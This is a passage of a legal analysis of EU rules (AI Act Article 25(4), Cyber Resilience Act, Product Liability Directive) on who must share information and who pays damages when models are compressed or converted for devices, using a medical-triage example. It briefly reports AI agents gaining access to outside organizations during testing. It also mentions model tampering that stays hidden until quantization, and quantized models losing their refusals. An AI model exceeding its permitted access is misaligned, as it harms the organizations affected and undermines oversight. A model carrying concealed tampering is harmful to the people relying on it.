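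It is less clear whether the exception covers narrower open-source models, such as one that only classifies skin lesions. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says the exception covers AI components other than general-purpose models, which implies that a narrow model is an exempt component. But since July the article has listed models separately from components, and the exception mentions only components. Legislators probably didn't mean to withdraw the exemption. The recital only encourages developers of exempt components to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

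It is hard to see how a written agreement would work when anyone can download the model, since the developer may never have heard of the triage device. Schnurr suggests that the provider make agreements with the companies it deals with directly, and that each of them get what it needs from its own suppliers. This is practical, but Article 25(4) mentions only the provider and its supplier, and Schnurr acknowledges that exchanges further up the chain would depend on the companies' own contracts. If the hardware maker never asked the developer about failures at 4 bits, it would have no information about them to give the provider.

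Schnurr also proposes that Article 25(4) should bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This would protect a web service whose owner doesn't know that a medical product uses it. But it would exempt most developers of open-weight models, because they rarely have a contract about a particular device. That is hard to reconcile with the legislators' decision to keep general-purpose models out of the open-source exception.

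The literal reading also has a problem, because a developer might have to negotiate with every start-up that downloaded its weights. Developers could reduce this work by publishing the weights with test results and standard terms that any provider of a high-risk system could accept.

### Where the chip vendor fits

The chip vendor's position depends on what it supplies. The table assumes the app integrator sells the triage software under its own name and is therefore the provider. The table follows the wording of Article 25(4), without Schnurr's direct-contract condition.

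| Company | What it supplies | Is an agreement necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A general-purpose model | Yes, even under an open-source license |
| Chip vendor offering only a converter | A tool, and usually software that runs on the device | Yes, unless the license is open-source |
| Chip vendor publishing ready-quantized files | A general-purpose model | Yes, even if the files are free |
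| Chip vendor optimizing a customer's model | A service or process | Yes |
| Hardware maker | A device containing the pruned model | Yes |

The rule appears to cover a vendor that offers only a converter, although the vendor could argue that its tool runs on an engineer's computer and never becomes part of the triage device. The Act's explanation of the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions supplies for retraining and testing models, integrating them into software, and other aspects of model development. Converting a model for a chip fits that description. The converted model also usually needs the vendor's software on the device, and that software is more clearly a component.

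Qualcomm's AIMET toolkit is open-source, so it would fall within the exception. A hosted conversion service normally would not, because customers use it without receiving it under an open license. A vendor whose tools are all open-source might still need an agreement about the processor, if the processor counts as a component of the AI system.

A vendor that publishes ready-quantized files is supplying a model. A 4-bit version of a general-purpose model can normally still do many different tasks, so the open-source exception is unlikely to apply. But the vendor is not the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines, because quantization takes almost no computation. It can therefore owe a customer information about the model without having to document it for the authorities.

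The duty is clearest when the vendor optimizes a customer's model, because the vendor has a direct contract, probably knows what the product is for, and may choose the quantization method. Schnurr suggests that the more an input affects the system's risks, the more information the provider should be able to request about it. By that measure, a vendor that chooses how to round a triage model to 4 bits should share much more than one that converts it at full precision, because full-precision conversion is much less likely to change the model's answers.

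### What the triage provider needs from the chip vendor

The Act doesn't list what a chip vendor must share. The conversion experiments described earlier suggest several things the triage device's provider should ask for, and most correspond to categories that Schnurr derives from the Act's requirements.

| Information | Why it matters | Related requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Source, number and content of the calibration samples | Different samples can produce models that give different answers | Data governance, accuracy |
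| Operations or settings that the compiler replaced or ignored | A compiler can discard settings without warning, as in Shin's test | Robustness |
| Numerical differences from the original on the exact chip | The same 8-bit file gave different answers on some processors | Accuracy |
| Default precision of the weights and the key-value cache | Quantizing the cache can weaken refusals even if the weights stay the same | Risk management |
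| Changes to the compiler and the software on the device | An update could change the device's answers | Monitoring after sale |
| Failures that other customers have reported | The triage device might have the same fault | Incident reporting |

The provider may need the calibration samples for a legal reason as well as a technical one. The Act's definition of validation data includes data used to tune a system's "non-learnable parameters", and the scales a converter sets arguably fit that description. If so, the samples must meet the Act's quality criteria for data, which include being sufficiently representative, and a provider can't show that they do if it knows nothing about them. GPTQ goes further by using sample text to adjust the weights themselves, which is closer to training.

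The vendor can still refuse some requests. Schnurr argues that each request must be necessary for a specific obligation, and that suppliers must share at least the relevant information that the provider can't reasonably get by itself. An app integrator with both the original and the converted model can measure the numerical differences itself, but it can't reconstruct the calibration set and may not notice if the compiler ignored a setting. If it received only the converted files, it also needs the vendor's help to compare them with the original.

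Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Schnurr recommends publishing general information for each version, sharing more specific details under a confidentiality agreement, and giving the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. A laboratory could check the chip's arithmetic routines, for example, and report the result to the provider without revealing the code. Sending the information only to a regulator is legally less certain, because the supplier's duty under Article 25(4) is to the provider. Trade secrets also have less explicit protection under that paragraph. Article 25(5) refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 but not to paragraph 4, so a supplier would have to rely on Recital 88.

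The agreement also needs to cover who starts the exchange. The provider can ask about calibration, but it can't ask about a compiler change it hasn't heard of, so the vendor should announce such changes without waiting for a request. To do that, the vendor needs to know which customers have built high-risk systems with its software.

### What nobody has to report

CERRE found several gaps in these rules before the final text appeared, and the July amendment didn't close them. The Act doesn't seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. Article 25(4) doesn't clearly require this for models either, since it mainly covers what suppliers give the provider. A developer that learns its model can fail dangerously after compression may therefore not know that a hardware maker has removed eight layers, or whom to warn.

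CERRE also notes that upstream companies often know little about how customers use their systems, even when those customers connect through the companies' own servers. A developer whose model runs on other companies' devices can see even less, because the nurses' questions never reach the developer. The provider of the triage device, in turn, may not know every company that worked on the model before it arrived.

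The third gap is that a company can opt out of Article 25(2) by ruling out high-risk use, but Article 25(4) has no equivalent. CERRE calls the relationship between the two paragraphs unclear. In July, legislators reworded the opt-out in Article 25(2) and rewrote Article 25(4) without adding one, so the difference is hard to dismiss as an oversight.

Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk use under Article 25(4) too, unless their conduct showed that they had accepted it. A vendor whose terms prohibited medical use could rely on those terms against an unknown customer, but not if its engineers had helped calibrate the triage model. This seems a fair compromise, though the text of Article 25(4) does not provide for it.

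### Fines for refusing to cooperate

The amended Act makes breaches of both paragraphs punishable. In March, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed on sanctions and on extending cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The report shows that Parliament was considering the Article 25 changes before the final negotiations, although A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists them among those that first emerged during that stage. The maximum fine for this class of breach is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website. For companies just above the EU's size limit for small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies.

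It is unclear whether the fine can apply to a chip vendor. The new provision covers the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers (organizations that use AI systems), authorized representatives, importers and distributors. The model developer is a provider, because that term includes companies that market general-purpose models. A vendor that supplies only a converter doesn't fit any of these categories. A vendor that publishes quantized files might not either, because it isn't the model's provider, and the Act's definition of a distributor refers to systems, not models.

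If this reading is correct, an authority could fine the app integrator for not having a written agreement but couldn't fine the vendor that refused to sign one. The integrator could be a small medical software company, and the vendor a chip company many times its size.

### License terms and the limits of contract

Many models and tools come with standard licenses that contain little about safety. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B under the Apache License 2.0, which offers the work "as is" and makes users responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. Anyone who redistributes modified files must state that they changed them, but doesn't have to describe the effect of the changes or inform the original developer. Qualcomm's AIMET has a BSD license, which also disclaims warranties.

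Meta's Llama 3 license contains a similar disclaimer and adds limits on use. Its acceptable use policy prohibits activities that risk death or injury, including uses related to operating "transportation technologies". That could rule out the driving function. It also prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine, which doesn't clearly rule out a triage device used by a qualified nurse. None of these licenses requires a customer to repeat safety tests after quantizing a model, so the customer decides what testing to do.

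A license of this kind may be a written agreement, but it doesn't specify the information and assistance that Article 25(4) requires. The developer could keep its disclaimer, because the Act does not require it to guarantee that the model is suitable for triage. But it would have to add terms covering matters such as the number formats it has tested, the failures it knows about and how a provider can get technical help.

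Companies have considerable freedom to divide the work. They can agree that the chip vendor will compare the converted model with the original, that the app integrator will test it on clinical cases, and that one will reimburse the other if a mistake leads to a fine. In Schnurr's view, a supplier covered by Article 25(4) can't contract out of the duty altogether, but the parties can define its scope as long as the provider can comply.

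A contract generally can't change who answers to the authorities, except in cases of rebranding. If a hospital substantially modifies a triage device, a contract can entitle it to help or money from the manufacturer, but the hospital is still the provider. A contract between the companies also can't take away an injured patient's rights.

Bargaining power will affect what these agreements contain. The German AI association KIBV (2026) urged legislators to stop companies from using contracts to push compliance obligations onto smaller providers, but Article 25 contains no such rule. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, and the European Commission's *Recital 90* says these should take account of particular sectors. Legislators added AI models to the list of supplies that need an agreement but not to the sentence about template terms, so the terms might cover converters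 more clearly than models.

Schnurr warns that voluntary cooperation may fail when a serious incident occurs. If the triage device misses a heart attack and the patient dies, its provider must investigate and work with the authorities. The Act does not separately require suppliers to help with the investigation, so any duty to help has to come from Article 25(4). An agreement is more useful if it already names a contact at the chip vendor, sets a deadline for answers and requires the vendor to keep its conversion records.

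### Cybersecurity duties that don't depend on a contract

The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties directly on companies that make hardware or software components and sell them separately. A chip vendor must assess the cybersecurity risks of its processor and software, deal with vulnerabilities, and provide security updates during a support period. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The European Commission says the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and the main obligations will apply from 11 December 2027. The Commission published its final guidance, with 67 practical examples, in July.

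These duties can apply to the chip vendor even though the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and type-approved vehicles, which have their own cybersecurity rules. A general-purpose processor doesn't become a medical device just because a manufacturer puts it in one. It is less clear whether the Act covers a file of model weights supplied on its own, because the Act defines software as computer code.

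Unlike the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in someone else's component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. Once the main obligations apply, the hardware maker will have to tell the chip vendor if it discovers that attackers can take control of the device through the vendor's software. But neither law clearly requires it to tell the vendor if it discovers that the vendor's converter makes the triage model miss heart attacks in older patients.

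The Cyber Resilience Act deals with protection against attacks, not with the quality of medical advice. Under the July amendment to the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but not its requirements on accuracy or robustness.

Some failures could fall under both laws. If an attacker used a flaw in the vendor's software to tamper with a model in the way Kaya mentions, so that the tampering stays hidden until the model is quantized, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the vendor to fix the flaw. Ordinary rounding errors could make the model just as dangerous, but they would not create that duty.

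## Who compensates people injured by an adapted model

A patient injured by a triage device can claim compensation without a contract with any of the companies that made it. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate people the product injures, even if the manufacturer was careful. This covers defects in software and in parts that other companies supplied. The patient therefore doesn't usually have to find out whether the model developer, the chip vendor or the app integrator caused the mistake. The cause still affects which company ultimately bears the loss, so the companies have to establish it among themselves.

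### When and where the new rules apply

The directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left a device first sold that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but the law firm Jones Day warns in its review *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a substantial modification after the start date may bring them under the new rules. The recitals of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* support this because they treat a substantially modified product as a new one. A triage device sold in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if its manufacturer replaces the model in 2028.

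A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. In about August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany then passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a blog article for small software firms. Austria's public consultation ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

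If a country has missed the deadline for adopting the directive, a patient there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but this may not be enough to support the patient's claim if the law was written with physical goods in mind. The patient might also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

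### Model weights and their manufacturers

Article 4 of the directive defines a product as any movable item, including software. The recitals count AI systems as software, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and treat anyone who is the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as its manufacturer. They exclude information, such as the content of an e-book or the "mere source code" of a program, and don't mention model weights on their own. A developer could argue that its weights are only a list of numbers and can do no harm until somebody else's program runs them.

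That argument probably won't succeed once the weights are in a device. A component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it, and a weights file fits this description. Weights also differ from an e-book because they determine what the device does rather than giving a reader information.

A manufacturer is a company that develops or makes a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name on it. In the cases below, the app integrator sells the finished triage device under its own name, so it is the manufacturer. If the device also carried the hardware maker's logo, the hardware maker would be a manufacturer too.

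Article 8 also makes a component manufacturer liable if its component was defective and made the whole product defective. This applies only if the product's manufacturer controlled the component's integration, either by integrating it or by agreeing to someone else doing so. An app integrator that chooses a model and builds it into a device has this control. The integrator has less responsibility for a symptom-checking app that a nurse installs without its agreement, because making installation possible doesn't alone count as consent. The patient would then have to sue the maker of the app.

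If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. This works well for packaged goods. When a European company downloads an open-weight model from a foreign server, the importer is less clear, though it might be that company.

### Free models inside commercial products

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the activity commercial, and so does collecting users' personal data for most purposes. Posting the software on a public repository isn't enough by itself. The AI Act's open-source exemption, by contrast, depends mainly on the license and on whether the developer charges for the model.

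Many open-weight models fall between these examples. A company may give away a model to attract customers to its cloud service, or a chip vendor may give away a converter to help sell its chips. The directive expressly covers commercial supply free of charge, so it probably applies to both. Januschewsky also thinks the business context matters more than the lack of a price, but isn't certain. A university laboratory that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt.

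An open-weight model might not count as free and open-source software. The recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may run, change and redistribute. Many developers publish weights but not their training code or data, and some licenses forbid certain uses.

The exemption protects the software's author, but a manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable to the patient for defects in that software. An app integrator that uses a university's model therefore takes on the whole risk and has no one to recover the compensation from under the directive.

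### What makes an adapted model defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, not of the particular patient. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, safety regulations and the needs of the intended users. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, they also consider whether it failed to do so. A triage device arguably has that purpose, and according to the recitals, people may expect more safety from medical devices that carry an especially high risk.

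One missed emergency doesn't prove a defect, because any triage method misses some. The fact that the 16-bit original was more accurate than the 4-bit version in the device doesn't prove one either. Under Article 7(3), the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make a product defective.

Poor results for a particular group could still make the model defective. In the earlier example of a 4-bit update, compression barely changed the overall number of urgent cases detected but caused many more misses among patients with dark skin. A court might accept the overall result and still decide that patients with dark skin were entitled to expect better. The directive sets no minimum detection rate, so the court would have to judge what was acceptable. A warning in the manual that accuracy may vary would not settle the question, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

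If one device has proved defective, a court may treat others from the same production series as defective without examining each one. This rule suits compressed models, since thousands of devices can contain an identical file. But in Shin's tests, the same 8-bit file gave different answers on different processors, so a manufacturer could argue that devices with different processors belong to different series.

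Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Under the old directive, people had to bear the first €500 of property damage, but the new one has no such threshold, and countries can't cap the total. National law determines whether a patient also receives money for pain and suffering. Only individuals have a right to compensation, so a hospital can't recover its own losses this way. However, an insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment may be able to take over the patient's claim.

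Discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses don't create a claim by themselves. Most of the safety regressions researchers have measured, such as giving stereotyped answers or answering requests the original model refused, are therefore outside the directive until they lead to an injury or other damage it covers.

### When changing a model makes a company its manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer under Article 8(2). Product liability law defines "substantial modification" first by reference to the safety rules for that product. For a high-risk triage device already on the market, those rules would include the AI Act's definition.

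Where safety rules set no threshold, the directive applies its own two-part test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. One recital lists similar conditions as alternatives, but the article requires both parts and takes precedence.

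This test probably applies to a general-purpose model, because the Commission's one-third threshold doesn't cover liability. One of Kadadekar's 4-bit models lost most of its refusals, although quantizing it took almost no computation. A chip vendor that supplied such a model commercially would not be its provider under the AI Act, but could be a manufacturer in a damages claim.

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer's control includes modifications by others that it "authorises or consents to", and an open license authorizes everyone to modify the model. Read literally, the article would give the developer control over every later version, which legislators may not have intended. Article 11(2) would then stop the developer from arguing that a substantial modification had introduced the defect after release.

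A narrower reading, under which the manufacturer must agree to a particular change, seems better. In the recitals' example, an appliance maker agrees to let another company supply updates for its appliance. A developer that has never heard of the modifier is in a very different position. But the recitals exclude only forms of consent weaker than a license, such as not prohibiting an add-on. No court has yet decided the question.

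An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and loses the right altogether ten years after the product reached the market. The ten-year period begins again when someone supplies a substantially modified version. It can extend to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Proving a defect, and the cost of a missing test

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be very hard without access to the companies' records, so Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible case. For the triage device, that evidence could include conversion logs, the list of calibration samples and any test results by patient group. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

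The duty applies only to evidence the defendant has. If the patient sues only the app integrator, the patient may be unable to get the chip vendor's records unless national law gives access to them. The patient therefore has a reason to sue both companies, and the integrator has a reason to secure access to the records by contract.

National rules also differ on what courts can order a defendant to disclose. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing. Neither approach clearly requires a company to carry out a test it has not already done.

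Article 10 reduces what the patient has to prove in several situations. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence it must disclose | The product was defective |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable or ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
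| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The presumption about safety requirements can make a claim harder to defend if a company skipped a test. Suppose the app integrator tests its model at 16 bits, converts it to 4 bits and ships it without retesting it. Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, a high-risk system must be tested before it goes on sale. A patient who shows that nobody tested the shipped version can ask the court to presume a defect. The integrator then has to show that the device was safe enough, but it lacks the test results that would have been its best evidence.

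The integrator could reasonably reply that Article 10 refers to a product that doesn't comply, and that a missing test could be a failure in the company's procedures rather than in the device. The recitals give the example of a product without a required logging function, which is a feature of the product itself. But the AI Act makes testing a requirement for the system, not just a duty of its provider. The patient's argument therefore seems plausible but not certain to succeed. It would be stronger if the patient also showed that the device failed the Act's accuracy requirement.

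Until those requirements apply, the patient would have to rely on medical device law, which already requires manufacturers to verify and validate their software. For a phone assistant with no high-risk use, there may be no specific testing requirement to breach.

The presumption for excessively difficult cases may then be more useful. The recitals mention machine learning and innovative medical devices as sources of complexity, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the model works. But the patient still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the outcome of the claim can depend on how the manufacturer recorded its tests.

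In the 4-bit update example, the compressed model missed 14 of the 100 urgent cases among patients with dark skin, and the original 16-bit model missed 5. Even if the compressed model missed those same 5, the original would have caught the other 9, so it would have caught at least 64 percent of the 14. Across all patients, the compressed model missed 45 cases and the original missed 40, so the original would have caught at least 5 of the 45, or 11 percent. A patient with dark skin could use the 64 percent figure to argue that compression was the likely cause of a missed case, but the 11 percent figure would be little help.

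If the device kept the photograph and the symptoms, an expert can run both versions of the model on them instead of relying on statistics. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties". Patients in those countries might benefit from the presumption more easily, though it is uncertain whether the directive allows this difference.

### One injury with three possible causes

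A patient with dark skin arrives at a clinic with an infected wound. The triage device rates the case as not urgent, the nurse sends the patient home, and the patient later loses a foot to the infection. The damage comes to €400,000. The hardware maker had supplied a module with a pruned 16-bit version of the developer's model. The app integrator fine-tuned that version, then ran the chip vendor's converter to produce the 4-bit model in the device.

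The device stored the photograph, so an expert can run several versions of the model on it. Assuming that pruning and fine-tuning did no damage, the results point to the cause:

| Version | Flaw in the original model | Flaw in the quantizer | Flaw in the calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's original, 16-bit | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Fine-tuned model, 16-bit | Wrong | Right | Right |
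| 4-bit, converted with representative images | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4-bit, converted with the integrator's images | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The expert would need to repeat the comparison on photographs of many similar wounds, because any change to the calibration samples can flip a borderline answer on a single photograph.

In all three cases, the patient can sue the app integrator for the full €400,000, provided the device was defective. The nurse's failure to question the rating doesn't reduce this amount, because under Article 13 a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. The patient's own fault could reduce it. The integrator is still liable if the defect arrived in a later update that it supplied.

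The integrator might raise the development risk defense, claiming that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the integrator knew. The defense would be hard to use here because a test on similar wounds would have revealed the problem, and researchers have already published warnings about compression. Germany keeps this defense, but Finland's draft doesn't include it.

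#### The flaw was in the original model

If the developer's model never learned to recognize infections on dark skin, the patient can try to sue the developer as well as the integrator, and possibly the hardware maker, because its module contained the flawed model. The chip vendor is not an obvious defendant, since its converter worked correctly, but it could be one if it had supplied the converted model itself.

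The developer has several possible defenses. It may be exempt if it released the model outside a commercial activity. It can also argue that its model wasn't defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to recognize infected wounds. Under Article 11(1)(f), a component manufacturer isn't liable if the problem is attributable to the design of the finished product, here the integrator's decision to use the model for triage. These arguments are strong if the developer warned against medical use, and much weaker if it advertised the model's skill with medical images.

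The hardware maker can use the same article if the integrator told it which model to install. It can't avoid liability merely by blaming the developer, because it also supplied a defective component.

The app integrator will probably bear most of the loss, and all of it if the developer's defenses succeed. Even if they fail, the integrator may have difficulty recovering money from the developer. Article 15 stops a license disclaimer from limiting the patient's claim, but it doesn't protect the integrator, whose right to recover from another company depends on national law and their contract.

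#### The chip vendor's quantizer introduced it

In the second case, the converter drops a setting without warning and the model can no longer recognize the infection. Whether the patient can sue the chip vendor as well as the integrator may depend on where the faulty software runs. If it runs on the device, the software is itself a component. If the vendor's online service produced the finished file, the file is arguably a component that the vendor manufactured.

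A converter that the integrator ran on its own computer is harder to classify. It never became part of the device, so the vendor could compare it to a faulty machine tool in another company's factory. The patient could reply that the converter is itself a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. The directive gives a claim to anyone injured by a defective product, not just its users. But a court might find the connection between the converter and the patient's injury too remote.

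The vendor can also argue that the integrator's instructions caused the defect, for example if the integrator insisted on a number format the vendor had advised against. But it can't reduce the patient's compensation by pointing out that the integrator failed to test the result. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole sum from either.

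The missing test matters when the companies divide the loss. German law has traditionally divided it according to who mainly caused the damage. A court might assign 70 percent to the vendor for the faulty converter and 30 percent to the integrator for shipping an untested model, so the vendor would pay €280,000 and the integrator €120,000. If the vendor's terms excluded its liability to business customers, and that exclusion was valid under national law, the integrator might have to pay the full €400,000.

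Article 12(2) lets a software supplier with fewer than 50 employees and limited turnover agree with the product's manufacturer that the manufacturer won't recover compensation from it. Major chip vendors are too large for this, but a start-up that specializes in compression might qualify. Freeman and colleagues found no such rule in the German and Slovak drafts. The German government considered one unnecessary because companies can already make these agreements under general contract law.

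#### The integrator's calibration data introduced it

In the third case, the converter works as designed, but the app integrator calibrated it with images of mostly light-skinned patients. No supplier's component was defective, so the patient's claim is mainly against the integrator. The patient could also claim against the chip vendor if its instructions were misleading, for instance if they recommended a standard set of images for any purpose. Otherwise, the vendor can show that its tool was sound and that the integrator chose the images.

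The integrator can argue little except that the device met reasonable expectations overall, so it and its insurer will normally bear the loss. If it bought the images from a data company, it probably can't recover from that company under the directive, which doesn't treat information as a product. It would have to sue under the purchase contract or national negligence law.

The cause of the defect matters much more to the patient if the app integrator is bankrupt. In the second case, the patient could still collect from the chip vendor if a court accepted that claim, but in the third there may be nobody else to sue. Medical device manufacturers must have sufficient financial coverage for product liability claims, which reduces the risk that a patient injured by the triage device gets no compensation. The directive has no general insurance requirement. It lets countries set up compensation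 schemes for victims who can't collect from anyone, but doesn't oblige them to.

### The dispute over further EU liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for harm caused by AI, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The directive could also have helped with claims that product liability law leaves out, such as discrimination, where national law provides for compensation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

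The European Parliament argued over the law's withdrawal on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to revive the law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, who had led Parliament's work on the July amendment to the AI Act, replied for the center-right that the Act was already a full rulebook, that parts of it weren't yet in force, and that Europe needed less regulation.

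Recent incidents have made the question more urgent. The interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) mentions reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organizations during testing. In it, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says that members of Parliament, including Axel Voss from the center-right, see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection when such experiments go wrong. So the disagreement is not entirely along party lines. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient.

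Each side overlooks something about current law. When a device injures someone, the Product Liability Directive will soon treat defective software like a defective charger, as van Sparrentak's comparison does. Kokalari's rulebook, the AI Act, lets authorities fine a company or order a recall, but it doesn't compensate anyone, so an injured person has to sue under another law.

The case for a new act is therefore strongest where the directive doesn't apply. The directive doesn't cover a company's financial losses, or harm from a model that never reached the market or went into service. For adapted models on devices, the most obvious gap is discrimination. A phone assistant that gave some groups worse advice after compression could affect millions of people without physically injuring any of them. A new law would help them only if it also dealt with the difficulty of proving that compression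 had changed the advice.

### How US law compares

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, with no national equivalent of the directive. Many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of legal principles by the American Law Institute. Under its component-parts doctrine, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

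This would usually protect a developer that publishes a general-purpose model and has no contact with the triage company. A chip vendor whose engineers help quantize and calibrate the triage model faces a greater risk of liability because it is taking part in the integration. The vendor can reduce that risk by staying out of the customer's project, even though its advice might make the device safer. The European rule has no condition about taking part in the integration, but Article 11(1)(f) offers similar protection when the fault is in the product's design.

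US manufacturers can also argue in their defense that someone altered the product after they sold it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker's hand was injured. New York's highest court held that the machine's manufacturer was not liable for a substantial change that made a safe product dangerous. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose safety guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about the dangers of foreseeable alterations. By analogy, a developer that knows its model becomes dangerous when quantized to 4 bits might not be liable for the quantization but could be liable for failing to warn of the danger. Other states treat foreseeable changes differently.

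A federal court in Florida applied the component theory to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the Character.AI chatbot app, died by suicide. She alleged that the underlying technology originated at Google and that Google had helped build it into the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue, including the claim against Google as a component manufacturer. The judge also accepted that the app could be a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

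The court ruled only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was a component manufacturer. The case is also a weak guide to whether a developer that only publishes weights would be liable, because Garcia alleged that Google did much more than that.

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla running its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked vehicle while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Two people were standing beside the parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon was killed and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver 67 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.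 In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to appeal.

Under the European directive, the victims could have claimed full compensation from Tesla if the system was defective, and Tesla would have had to recover the driver's share itself. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up most of what the Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay. Tesla had also designed the system and sold it under its own name. If several companies had adapted the driving model, the plaintiffs might also have had to show which one introduced the flaw.

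## Why the carmaker answers to vehicle approval authorities

A vehicle regulator normally deals only with the company that holds the type approval, an authority's certification that a vehicle type meets the rules and may be sold. For a finished car, that company is the carmaker. The AI Act does not change this. A crash victim, however, may be able to sue several of the companies that adapted the car's driving model.

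### What the AI Act leaves to vehicle law

The driving function in the running example will count as high-risk from August 2028, but few of the Act's provisions will apply to it directly, because vehicle approval law is in Section B of Annex I. Article 2(2), which the European Union rewrote in July 2026, lists the provisions that will apply: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other EU laws. This limit covers only AI systems, so the developer of the original general-purpose model keeps whatever documentation and copyright duties it already had.

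Legislators intended the Act's requirements to reach cars indirectly. Article 107, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, adds a paragraph to the EU's type-approval regulation about delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission makes under powers that legislators gave it. When the Commission adopts delegated acts on AI safety components in vehicles, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Article 109 adds a similar duty to *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, the vehicle safety law that is the legal basis for the EU's automated-driving rules. Both duties have applied since 27 July 2026.

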